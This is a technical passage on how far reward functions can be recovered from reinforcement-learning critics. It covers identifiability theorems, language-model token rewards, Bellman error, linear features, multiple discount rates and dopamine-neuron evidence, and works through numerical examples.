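Skalse and colleagues rank sources by which reward functions they cannot be used to tell apart. Source A is at least as informative as source B if any two reward functions that give the same A also give the same B. Anything computed from a source is therefore at least as ambiguous about the reward as the source itself. For example, state values can be computed from action values and the policy, so they can't resolve any ambiguity about the reward that remains when the action values are known.

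Their theorems assume unlimited data and a known environment, policy model and discount rate, and they let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. This table gives the main results:

| Source | What it leaves free in the reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of episodes | rewards for moves that can't happen |
| Action values | how the reward for an action divides among its possible next states |
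| Advantages, or a policy that favours better actions by a known softmax rule | the same, plus potential shaping |
| All optimal policies | any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Total reward of each complete episode | shaping that doesn't change the values of starting states, and rewards for moves the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | shaping that shifts the values of all starting states equally, and rewards for moves the agent can't reach |

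Action values determine the reward up to the S'-redistribution described earlier. This ambiguity disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, and in a deterministic environment it affects only transitions that never occur.

An advantage is an action value minus the state value, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. A Boltzmann policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where A* is the optimal advantage and β is a constant. An observer who knows β can calculate the differences between advantages from the probabilities, and then the advantages themselves, because the best action has an advantage of 0. The policy and the optimal advantages therefore hold the same information, and neither determines the absolute level of the values.

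Comparisons of pieces of episodes reveal more than action values do, partly because the pieces can be as short as a single move, so a rater can compare one move with nothing at all. If the rater prefers the move 73% of the time, the standard formula puts its reward at 1, because the rate of mistakes depends on the difference in reward. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only which reward was larger. The result requires the rater's mistakes to follow the assumed noise model exactly, and people's mistakes are unlikely to do so.

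Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not. They add that the gain is limited because most sources within one environment are ambiguous in similar ways. State values and a policy are an exception. If the agent is optimal with the entropy bonus, the formula in the previous section gives the reward for every action from these two sources. In the example with two roads, a fair coin toss is optimal for such an agent only if both roads give the same reward, so knowing its policy would rule out rewards of 5 and −5.

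### Why potential shaping doesn't affect a critic in a known environment

Papers on reward learning often state that rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping, which is true when the rewards are inferred from behaviour. In the chain, suppose a function Φ is 5 in B and 0 elsewhere. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the rewards gives 4.5 in A, −5 in B and 10 in C. The agent's choices between actions don't change. In an episode that starts in A, the discounted −5 in B cancels the 4.5 in A, so the total discounted reward is still 8.1.

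The critic does change. B is now worth −5 + 9 = 4, while A and C are still worth 8.1 and 10. In general, shaping replaces V with V − Φ, so two rewards that differ by shaping give the same critic only if Φ is 0 in every state. Someone who knows the transitions and the discount rate, and sees that the critic gives B a value of 9, can rule out the shaped reward.

Recovering the unshaped reward from behaviour alone is much harder. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is designed to learn the reward and the shaping as separate functions by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of the current policy. Kang shows that a perfectly trained classifier recovers the advantage, which the expert's action probabilities already reveal. The advantage can then be split into reward and shaping when the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic,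 the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. Even then, the reward is known only up to a constant.

### A recovered reward may fail in another environment

Knowing one environment is enough to explain the values learned there, but people often want to know the reward so they can predict what will happen elsewhere. The earlier warning about transfer rests on Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, which applies to any true reward and any two sets of dynamics. For the actions whose transition probabilities differ, we can choose any numbers, and some reward function will have those numbers as its expected rewards in the second environment while having the same action values as the true reward in the first.

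Suppose an action in A leads to B or C with equal probability, and its recovered reward is 0. Both outcomes might give a reward of 0, or B might give 500 and C −500, which also average to 0. If the probability of B rises to 60%, the expected reward is still 0 in the first case, but in the second it is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100. With rewards of 5,000 and −5,000, it would be 1,000. Whenever two probability distributions over outcomes differ, however slightly, we can choose rewards that average to any given number under the first and any other given number under the second.

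Different rewards can produce the same action values only if the reward depends on where the agent lands, as in a game that awards a point when the ball crosses a line. If the reward depends only on the state and action, action values determine it completely, and it can safely be used with new dynamics. State values are less reliable for this even then, because they give only an average over the two roads from A, not the reward for each road.

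### When only the discount rate is unknown

An outsider might be able to observe the environment and the agent's behaviour without seeing the training code. The transitions are then known but the discount rate isn't. For the chain, the operator gives

r(A) = 8.1 − 9γ, r(B) = 9 − 10γ, r(C) = 10.

The ten-dimensional set of explanations is now a line. Knowing the reward in any one state leaves only one explanation, provided that the average value of what follows that state isn't 0. For example, if B's reward is 0, then 9 − 10γ = 0, so γ = 9/10 and A's reward is also 0. Knowing that C's reward is 10 wouldn't help, because the episode ends there and the discount rate has no effect.

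Weaker facts also constrain γ. If no reward is negative, γ can't exceed 0.9. If A and B have the same unknown reward, then 8.1 − 9γ = 9 − 10γ, which again gives 0.9. Someone who wrongly believes that B's reward is 1 will conclude that γ is 0.8 and A's reward is 0.9. A second known reward can reveal the error, because the two rewards would then imply different discount rates.

Economists face a harder version of this problem with dynamic discrete choice models. They observe people's decisions over time, such as when to replace a bus engine, and infer both what those people value and how patient they are. Kang proves that the standard form of the model is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The deliberate randomness in reinforcement learning corresponds to a private influence on the decision that the economist can't see.

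Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices alone don't identify the discount rate. Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that for every discount rate, some set of preferences fits the data, so researchers usually assume a plausible figure such as 0.95.

Even with a known discount rate, the level of the values is missing, as it is for any observer of behaviour. The classical remedy is an anchor action, one action in each state whose payoff the economist knows. Suppose the agent in A could stop at any time for a payoff of 0. With an entropy weight of 1, it stops with probability exp(−V(A)). If it stops about three times in 10,000 visits, A must be worth about 8.1. If the anchor action leads to further states instead of ending the episode, the values satisfy

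V(s) = γ E[V(s') | anchor] − log π(anchor|s).

This is a Bellman equation in which the last term takes the place of the reward, so it has one solution. With the anchor, an observer can reconstruct from behaviour what a critic would have stored. Economists often set the anchor's payoff to 0 without evidence. Abbring and Daljord warn that this choice does not affect the fit but can change the predictions for new circumstances.

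Economists look for an exclusion restriction to find the discount rate. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, describes it as a variable that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. For example, the resale price of a textbook doesn't change what the book is worth to a student this term, so a student who ignores that price probably cares little about the future.

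Abbring and Daljord prove that one restriction on current payoffs generally leaves several possible discount rates, though only finitely many if rates close to 1 are excluded. In some settings, including problems about when to stop, only one remains. Many economists had assumed that one such restriction determines the rate, partly because researchers cited a theorem by Magnac and Thesmar that doesn't apply to restrictions on current payoffs. That theorem yields a single rate, but it requires two states to match in a quantity that includes future payoffs.

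A critic supplies the values directly, so the unknown discount rate appears only once in the equation, as in 9 − 10γ = 0, and there is one solution. Economists don't observe values and have to calculate them from choices using the unknown rate. The rate therefore appears many times in their equation, which can have several solutions.

All of this assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor, but people often discount the first step more steeply than later ones. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) models this with two discount factors. Its method requires at least two exclusion restrictions to identify them.

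### Rewards read from language models

Language models are a favourable case. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added, so the transitions are known exactly and involve no chance. The policy is stored in the model, which gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers who train such models on human feedback typically don't discount, so γ is 1. However, published models usually don't include a critic.

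Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, ask what can be read from the model without one. They consider training that rewards good answers and penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. If λ is the weight of the penalty and training has reached its optimum, then

λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s).

Computing the left-hand side requires only the probabilities from the two models. The right-hand side is the reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the value function as the potential.

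Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model receives a reward of 10 when it finishes. The value is 6 at the prompt, 6 after the first token and 9 after the second. The left-hand side is then 0 for the first token, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. The second token gets the most credit because it raised the expected reward most, even though the whole reward came with the third. The three numbers add up to 4, which is the reward of 10 minus the prompt's value of 6. That 6 is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the sums rank whole answers correctly even though the individual numbers aren't rewards.

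Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had trained to summarize Reddit posts using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores singled out both errors. This is good evidence that the scores can locate what makes an answer bad, although it comes from a few inspected examples. But people had compared only whole summaries, so the result doesn't show that a reward was attached to those tokens.

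The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, any language model's logits are the optimal soft action values for some reward. The existence of such a reward is therefore no evidence of how the model was trained, as with the critic whose values were 3, −7 and 42.

Later work looks for rewards in models that were trained without them. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li and colleagues proved in 2025 that ordinary next-token training produces logits that are optimal action values for an inverse reinforcement learning problem. They assume that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. Applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to the logits gives what they call the endogenous reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same identity to obtain rewards for training models to reason, arguing that the two problems have the same set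 of optimal solutions.

That set contains many solutions, however. Suppose the model has a choice between two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, 88% and 12%, so next-token training gives no basis for choosing between the pairs. But the higher pair raises the value of that position by 5, which adds 5 to the inferred reward for either token and subtracts 5 from the inferred reward for the preceding token. Because next-token training shares its set of solutions with an inverse reinforcement learning problem, it has the same ambiguity. An actual network's logits do have a definite level, but the training text doesn't determine it.

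*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that training on example answers is equivalent to the reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective, so Kang's argument about the undetermined level also applies here. The paper's method treats a token's log-probability as the task reward plus shaping, and removes the value term to avoid estimating it, without trying to recover the level. This is reasonable for further training because shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

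Taking the reward to be λ log π(a|s) is less suitable for finding out where rewards came from. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the optimal soft value of every state is then 0, which amounts to assuming that the future never matters. This resembles the immediate-rewards explanation of the chain, because it treats each action's appeal as its own reward. But we could rule this one out if the critic contained values other than 0.

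Other researchers add assumptions about the form of the reward. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to reconstruct their training goals, and acknowledges that many rewards fit the same behaviour. One method it describes assumes the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, and picks the weights that separate the expert's behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin. The answer is unique only because the method fixes the features and the rule for choosing weights.

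A saved token-level critic would supply the missing values. Rearranging the equation of Rafailov and colleagues gives

r(s,a) = λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s').

For the three-token answer, the results are 0 + 6 − 6 = 0, 3 + 6 − 9 = 0 and 1 + 9 − 0 = 10, which are the rewards the model received. Some training methods for language models already learn such a critic, so keeping it would require little more than storage. The critic would have to estimate the total that the policy was trained to maximize, including the penalty. The policy would also have to be optimal for that total, which real training only approximates.

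The ordinary inverse operator still works if the policy isn't optimal. The value of a text minus the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the average reward for the next token, minus the penalty. The penalty can be computed from the two models and added back. This method makes no assumption about how well training went, but it requires running the critic on every possible next token, or on a sample of them, and it gives only the average reward, not the reward for each token. Averaging the token rewards from the other formula always gives the same number, so when the policy isn't optimal, that formula still gets the average right and is wrong only in how it divides the reward among tokens.

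## How much survives when the critic is only approximately right?

Training usually stops slightly before the values are exact. After ten episodes of TD learning, the critic for the three-state chain stored 7.66, 8.90 and 9.99. The inverse Bellman operator converts these values to rewards of about −0.35 in A, −0.09 in B and 9.99 in C. The reward in C is nearly right, but A and B seem to have small penalties that don't exist.

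### How errors in values become errors in rewards

Write V̂ for the critic's values, r̂ for the rewards recovered from them, and e = V̂ − V for the errors in the values. Applying the operator to V̂ and to V and subtracting gives

r̂ − r = e − γP_π e.

If no value is wrong by more than ε, the error in a state's own value contributes at most ε to the error in the recovered reward, and the errors in the values of the states that can follow it contribute at most γε. The recovered reward is therefore wrong by at most (1 + γ)ε. It is wrong by exactly that much when the state's value is too high by ε and the values of all the states that can follow it are too low by ε, or the reverse.

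The critic's error can nearly double in the recovered reward, which matters when γ is near 1 because rewards are then small compared with values. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount rate of 0.99. Every state then has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A critic with a 1% error is off by 1, so the recovered reward can be off by 1.99. It could be anywhere between −0.99 and 2.99, so an observer couldn't be sure even of its sign. Recovering the reward to within 10% would require values accurate to about 0.05%. With a discount rate of 0.9, the same 1% error would put the reward off by at most 19%.

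That is the worst case. Errors that neighboring states share distort the recovered reward much less. If every value is too high by 1, the recovered reward is 1.01. If the errors are independent across states, with a standard deviation of 1, and each state has only one successor, the error in the recovered reward has a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The critic is also more reliable over long stretches than over single steps. When we add up the discounted recovered rewards over n steps, the values in between cancel, leaving the value at the start minus γⁿ times the expected value at the end. The total is wrong by at most (1 + γⁿ)ε. In the example, the true total over 10 steps is 9.56 and the error is at most 1.90, or 20%. Over 100 steps, it is at most about 2%. An approximate critic may show which part of a long episode the reward comes from, even if it can't show which state.

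A critic can be accurate enough to choose good actions but too inaccurate to recover the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 1994 proof by Singh and Yee that an agent that chooses its actions using optimal values with errors of up to ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in any state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this bound is 198, which the survey describes as pessimistic but finite. A loss that large requires bad choices at step after step. If the best action's value always exceeds the others' by more than 1.98, an agent that looks one step ahead always picks it and loses nothing, but the recovered rewards can still be off by 1.99.

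### Accurate values with inaccurate rewards, and the reverse

The difference between the recovered reward and the real one, r̂ − r, is called the Bellman error in reinforcement learning. It is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the critic's values are put into it. Many algorithms are designed to reduce this error, because it is zero in every state only if all the values are correct. We can therefore use research on the Bellman error, though it was done for other purposes, to learn how well recovered rewards match the real ones.

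In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) asked whether a small Bellman error means that the values are accurate. They worked with action values, for which the same formulas hold. They proved that if the largest Bellman error is 1 and the discount rate is 0.99, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The upper end occurs when every value is too high by 100. The errors in neighboring values then nearly cancel, so each recovered reward is off by only 1.

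The researchers tested this on five simulated robots. They took the policy from a fully trained agent and used three methods to learn its action values. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the critic to minimize the squared Bellman error on the data. Fitted Q-evaluation moves each value toward a target computed from a frozen copy of the critic. The Monte Carlo method fits the reward totals that the agent collected. The simulator and the policy were both deterministic, so the researchers could compute the Bellman error exactly, and they estimated the true values by running the policy.

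In one experiment they trained each critic on a single run of 1,000 steps, so that no relevant transition was missing. The average errors on two of the robots were:

| Robot | Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| HalfCheetah | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| HalfCheetah | Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Hopper | Residual minimization | 0.07 | 5.54 |
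| Hopper | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Hopper | Monte Carlo | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On these robots, the critic with the most accurate values would give the least accurate rewards. The inverse operator would recover HalfCheetah's rewards with an average error of 0.41 from the first critic, whose values were off by more than 23. The pattern did not hold on two other robots, Ant and Humanoid, where the Monte Carlo critic had the smallest error in both values and rewards.

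The gap was wider when a noisier version of the policy had collected the data. At the highest noise level on Humanoid, residual minimization had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, against 484 for fitted Q-evaluation. Yet its values were off by 63% of the average true value, while those from fitted Q-evaluation were off by 10%. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics from the same method on the policy's own data, a lower Bellman error did go with more accurate values. For residual minimization, the correlations between Bellman error and value error were between 0.74 and 0.99 on that data, but between −0.46 and −0.83 on data from a slightly noisy policy.

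Missing data explains much of this. Suppose every recording of the chain stops at B, so training never includes C, and the critic's random initial weights happen to give C a value of 100. Values of 90 in B and 81 in A then satisfy the Bellman equation in every recorded state. The inverse operator correctly returns rewards of 0 in A and B. It also returns a reward of 100 in C, which nobody received, and attributes all of A's value of 81 to that reward.

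Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data is missing even one situation that the policy would go on to reach, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data. Part of a critic's value may therefore come from a gap in its training data rather than from any reward. Counting the visits to each state in the data will expose this, but comparing the recovered rewards with the recorded ones won't.

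### What shared features hide

More training and better data would reduce the errors so far. Another kind of error remains however long training lasts, because a critic for a large environment can't store a separate number for every state. A linear critic describes each state by a list of features, x(s), and computes its value as a weighted sum, V̂(s) = w·x(s). TD learning changes the weights:

w ← w + α [r(s) + γ w·x(s') − w·x(s)] x(s).

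Training settles where the average change is zero. Solving for w gives

w = A⁻¹b, where A = E[x(s)(x(s) − γx(s'))ᵀ] and b = E[r(s)x(s)].

The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. The resulting feature weights are called the TD fixed point, and *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point* (2010) gives an equivalent formula for them. They are unique if the agent learns from the states its own policy visits and no feature is a linear combination of the others. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) extends the proof of convergence to redundant features.

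The matrix A depends on the features, the dynamics, the policy, the discount rate and the visit frequencies. The reward enters only through b, which has one entry per feature. Two reward functions with the same b give the same critic. The critic therefore depends only on the reward's projection onto the features, which is the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward when frequently visited states count for more. With 10,000 states and 100 independent features, 9,900 dimensions of the reward remain undetermined even if an observer knows everything else exactly.

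Suppose an agent alternates forever between two rooms, with a discount rate of 0.9 and a single feature that equals 1 in both. Here A is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and b is the average reward. Rewards of 4 and 0 in the two rooms, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 all give b = 2, so the critic assigns each room a value of 2/0.1 = 20. If the rewards are 4 and 0, the true values are 21.05 and 18.95, but the critic can't represent the difference. The inverse operator returns 20 − 18 = 2 for both rooms, whichever of the three pairs of rewards produced the critic.

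The same thing happens in the chain if A and B share a feature and C has its own. C is still worth 10. The shared value v has to balance the TD errors in A and B:

(0 + 0.9v − v) + (0 + 9 − v) = 0,

so v = 8.18. From these values the operator recovers a reward of 0.82 in A and a penalty of 0.82 in B, neither of which exists. All that the critic determines about these two rewards is that they add up to 0, so rewards of 5 and −5 would have produced the same values. C's reward is still certain to be 10.

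Parr, Li and colleagues showed in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* that approximating values linearly is equivalent to approximating the environment linearly. In the chain, the values 8.18 and 10 are exact for a simpler environment, in which A and B are one state that leads back to itself half the time and to C the other half. With those transitions, the operator gives the merged state a reward of 8.18 − 0.9 × (0.5 × 8.18 + 0.5 × 10) = 0, the true average of the rewards at A and B. An observer who knows which states share features can therefore recover this average without inferring a false difference between the two rewards.

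The false split is different without discounting. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) study undiscounted tasks in which an agent can't tell some states apart. They show that if the agent always enters such a group in the same way, the useful value for the whole group is the value at its entrance. The earlier explanation of the chain with no discounting had rewards of −0.9, −1 and 10. If A and B share a feature, their common value is A's true value, 8.1. The operator then gives A a reward of 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 and B a reward of 8.1 − 10 = −1.9, so the total reward for crossing the group is assigned to its exit.

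Adjusting the critic afterwards doesn't help. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes corrections that make the Bellman errors average out to zero among states with the same predicted value. The discounted critic with a shared value of 8.18 already meets this condition, because its errors of 0.82 and −0.82 cancel. The paper notes that such a correction can't restore information lost when a state is reduced to its predicted value.

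The analysis so far assumes a critic for one fixed policy. Q-learning instead estimates the values of the best actions while it is still finding out which actions those are. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that with linear features, Q-learning's fixed point may not exist or may not be unique. If there are several fixed points, even the true reward doesn't determine which critic will result. Neural networks learn their own features, so the formula for w doesn't carry over directly. But a network that represents two states identically must still give them the same value.

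### Why data can't always measure the error

An observer with recordings of the training can check the recovered rewards against the recorded ones if the observer can tell the states apart and the agent has visited each of them many times. If the recordings contain only features of the states, the check can fail even with unlimited data. Sutton and Barto proved this in 2018 by constructing two processes that generate identical data.

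In the first process, state X always leads to state Y, with a reward of 0. From Y, the agent either stays in Y with a reward of −1 or returns to X with a reward of 1, with equal probability. The second process has two versions of Y that look the same to the observer, and X leads to either one with equal probability. Version Y₁ always returns to X with a reward of 1. Version Y₂ always gives −1 and then leads to Y₁ or Y₂ with equal probability. In both processes, the observer sees an X followed by a 0, then a run of Ys, each followed by −1 except the last, which is followed by 1. A run of k Ys has probability 2⁻ᵏ in both.

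A critic that assigns 0 to every state is exactly right for the first process, where Y's average reward is 0. In the second process, the average rewards are 1 in Y₁ and −1 in Y₂, so the rewards of 0 that this critic implies are off by 1 in each. The agent spends a third of its time in each of the three states, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3, compared with 0 in the first process. Because the two processes produce the same data, no algorithm can estimate this error from the data. Nor can it find the critic that minimizes the error, because the best value for X is 0 in the first process but approaches −1/2 in the second as the discount rate approaches 1.

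Sutton and Barto found that the value error also can't be measured from such data. But the weights that minimize it are the same for every process that generates the same data, so a learner can still find them. Eberhard and colleagues propose replacing the Bellman error with a "Bellman risk", defined only in terms of observed features and rewards, and prove that it is equal for all processes that generate the same data. A learner can therefore train on it, but an observer can't use it to tell whether Y is one state with an average reward of 0 or two states whose rewards cancel.

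Random transitions make a critic hard to check even when all states are distinguishable. In the explanation of the chain where nothing is discounted but the episode ends at B 10% of the time, B is worth 9 and its reward is 0. The reward inferred from a single observed move is 9 − 10 = −1 if the agent reaches C, or 9 − 0 = 9 if the episode ends. These average 0, as they should, but their squares average 9, so someone who judged the critic by squared differences on single moves would think it badly wrong. Estimating the squared Bellman error directly requires two independent next states from the same starting state, which a simulator can provide but a recording of a large environment rarely does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) accordingly warns that the Bellman error can't be estimated from data without further assumptions.

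### Training practices that change the recovered reward

Developers of game-playing agents sometimes clip rewards, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. In the chain, C's reward would become 1 and the critic would learn 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The operator recovers the clipped reward perfectly. Clipping preserves the original reward's location and sign but not its size, which could have been 1, 10 or 1,000.

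Normalization is easier to undo. If the training code divides every reward by 5, an observer who knows this can multiply the recovered rewards by 5. If the code instead shifts and rescales the critic's outputs, the observer has to reverse the change before applying the operator. For example, subtracting 9 from each value in the chain gives −0.9, 0 and 1, and the operator would then produce rewards of −0.9, −0.9 and 1. If the scale is a running average that drifts during training, values that the critic last updated at different times may be in different units, and no single factor will correct them.

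Many deep learning agents train with a target network, a frozen copy of the critic that supplies the next state's value and is replaced periodically. Once training has converged, the copy and the critic agree, but before then, using one instead of the other can change the recovered reward. Suppose the chain's critic starts at 0 and fits its targets exactly before each replacement. After the second round it stores 0, 9 and 10, while the copy still holds 0, 0 and 10. Applying the operator to the critic alone gives A a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 9 = −8.1. Using the copy's value for B gives 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is correct. An engineer who saves an unfinished critic should therefore save its target network as well.

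Multi-step returns also change the targets. A two-step return combines two rewards with the critic's estimate for the state after them. If every state has its own value and the data comes from the current policy, this leads to the same final values as one-step learning. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) notes that this generally isn't true when states share features. When A and B share a feature, two-step targets of 8.1 and 9 give them a common value of 8.55, where one-step learning gave 8.18. In one-step learning, adding rewards to A and B leaves the common value unchanged if the added rewards sum to 0. In two-step learning, B's reward counts once in B's target and again, discounted, in A's, so the added rewards must instead satisfy r(A) + 1.9r(B) = 0.

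Longer returns can improve the values. According to *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that giving longer returns more weight tightens the worst-case bound on the approximation error. But the false rewards don't necessarily shrink as the values improve. With the shared value of 8.55, the operator gives 0.86 in A and −0.45 in B.

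How often the agent visits a state affects how much that state's reward contributes to the values learned by a critic with shared features. Suppose the agent with two rooms spends only one step in a thousand in the second room. A reward of 2,000 there and none in the first room averages 2 per step, so both rooms get a value of 20, just as they would with a reward of 2 in each. All the value could therefore come from a room the agent rarely enters. Training code that replays some experiences more often than others changes these proportions, so an observer needs to know how often each state appears in the training updates, which may differ from how often the agent visits it.

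## What can several critics reveal that one cannot?

The value from a single critic does not separate the size of a reward from its delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 8.1 could come from a reward of 8.1 now or a reward of 10 two steps away. A second critic with a different discount factor can distinguish these cases, because the discount factor affects the value of a delayed reward but not of an immediate one.

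### Critics with different discount rates

Let R_t(s) be the expected reward t steps after state s under the agent's policy. The value of s at a discount rate γ is then

V_γ(s) = R_0(s) + γR_1(s) + γ²R_2(s) + …

The first term, R_0(s), is the reward in s. At γ = 0 all the other terms vanish, so a critic with a discount rate of 0 stores the rewards. Anyone who can train another critic in the same environment can therefore recover the rewards by setting its discount rate to 0. The problem is harder for an observer who has only the critics that someone else trained, at discount rates chosen for other purposes.

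Suppose we have the usual critic for the chain, with values 8.1, 9 and 10 and an unknown discount rate. We also have a critic trained in the same environment, under the same policy, with a discount rate that we know to be 0.5. The six explanations agree about the original critic, but they give six different sets of values for the new one:

| Explanation | Value of A at γ = 0.5 | Value of B | Value of C |
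|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed prize | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Immediate rewards | 15.1 | 14 | 10 |
| Mixture | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Cost of moving | 1.1 | 4 | 10 |
| Risk of ending | 2.03 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Jump | 4.1 | 5 | 10 |

(The immediate rewards fit the original critic with any transitions. The table assumes that A leads to B and B to C.)

If the new critic's values are 2.5, 5 and 10, they rule out every explanation in the table except the delayed prize, but some explanations outside the table still fit both critics. For example, suppose A gives a reward of 0.225, and the agent then stays in A 40% of the time, moves to B 49% of the time and jumps to C 11% of the time. If B and C work as they do in the delayed prize, A is worth exactly 8.1 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 2.5 at 0.5, matching both critics.

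The comparison works only if we know the new critic's discount rate. Critics with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 in a world without risk have the same values as critics with rates of 1 and about 0.556 in a world where A and B each carry a 10% chance of ending the episode.

Both critics must also evaluate the same policy. Agents with different discount rates often learn to behave differently. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now or wait two steps for a reward of 10. At a discount rate of 0.9, waiting is worth 8.1, so the agent waits. At 0.5, waiting is worth only 2.5, so it takes the 3. An observer who assumed that the values 8.1 and 3 came from the same reward would compute a delay of about 1.7 steps, which matches neither option.

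### How many discount rates are enough?

In an environment with n states, n + 1 exact critics with different known discount rates determine the reward in every state, even if the transitions are unknown. For the chain, four critics are enough.

To see why, suppose two explanations both fit all the critics. Take one state, and let d be the difference between the rewards that the two explanations assign to it. Let D be the list of differences between their transition probabilities from that state. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

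d + γ D·V_γ = 0

at each critic's discount rate. Every entry of V_γ is a polynomial in γ of degree at most n − 1, divided by the determinant of I − γP_π, which has degree at most n. Multiplying by that determinant turns the left-hand side into a polynomial of degree at most n. Such a polynomial can't have n + 1 zeros unless it is zero everywhere. At γ = 0 the determinant is 1 and the polynomial equals d, so d = 0 and the two explanations agree about the reward.

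This looks like a way out of the whole problem, but it requires exact values. Suppose we know that episodes last at most three steps. The value of A is then R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2, and three critics are enough to find A's own reward, R_0. With discount rates of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, which are typical of rates that developers use, the solution is

R_0 = 209 V_0.9 − 445.5 V_0.95 + 237.5 V_0.99.

From the true values of A (8.1, 9.025 and 9.801), the formula correctly returns 0. But if each value is wrong by up to 0.01, the result can be wrong by up to 8.9. The three critics' rates are all close to 1, so the formula has to magnify the slight differences between their values to calculate what a critic with a rate of 0 would store. With rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the same errors of 0.01 change the result by at most about 0.02. Longer episodes have more delays to separate, so they need more critics, which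 usually magnifies the errors further.

A single critic with a low discount factor may therefore be more useful than many with high ones. At γ = 0.1, a state's value is its reward plus only a tenth of the average value of the next state. In the chain, A, B and C would have values of 0.1, 1 and 10, which suggests that the reward comes from C.

Adding critics with different discount rates cannot separate a task reward from an exploration bonus if every critic learned from their sum. The extra critics recover the total reward in each state, but any split of that total into task reward and bonus would produce the same critics.

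### Discount rates in dopamine neurons

Some animals appear to have several critics of this kind. Neuroscientists have long modeled the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons as a TD error, usually with one discount rate for all the neurons. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the neurons share a rate.

The derivation starts from the same series, written for many discount rates at once. The list of values equals a matrix of discount factors times the list of expected rewards at each delay. This is a discrete Laplace transform, which has an inverse, so the values can in principle be turned back into a timeline of rewards. Because the exact inverse magnifies errors, Masset and colleagues use a regularized version, which suppresses the combinations of values most sensitive to noise.

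In simulations on a track of 15 states, the size and time of a single reward varied between episodes, and a network had to report the reward's time from the values at the start. It could do this reliably with three discount rates (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99) but not with one, because a small early reward and a large late one can have the same value at a single rate.

The method also worked before the values had converged, and the chain shows why. After four episodes of TD learning with a step size of one half, A has a value of 2.53. A critic with a discount rate of 0.5, trained on the same episodes from the same starting values, gives it 0.78. The ratio is 3.24, the same as between the final values of 8.1 and 2.5. It equals (0.9/0.5)², so the reward is two steps away. But the estimate of the reward's size is wrong, because dividing 2.53 by 0.81 gives about 3.1 instead of 10. The shortcut also requires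 that there is only one reward ahead and that both critics have learned at the same speed.

Eight mice learned that four odors predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 dopamine neurons and analyzed the 50 that met their criteria. Some responded strongly only to the odor with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron with the average factor would respond 56% as strongly to a reward one second away as to an immediate one.

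Masset and colleagues estimated each neuron's discount factor from half of the trials and applied the regularized inverse to its responses in the other half. The resulting timelines peaked close to the true delays. When they shuffled the neurons' identities, the prediction failed. The decoder also beat a model with a single discount rate at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds.

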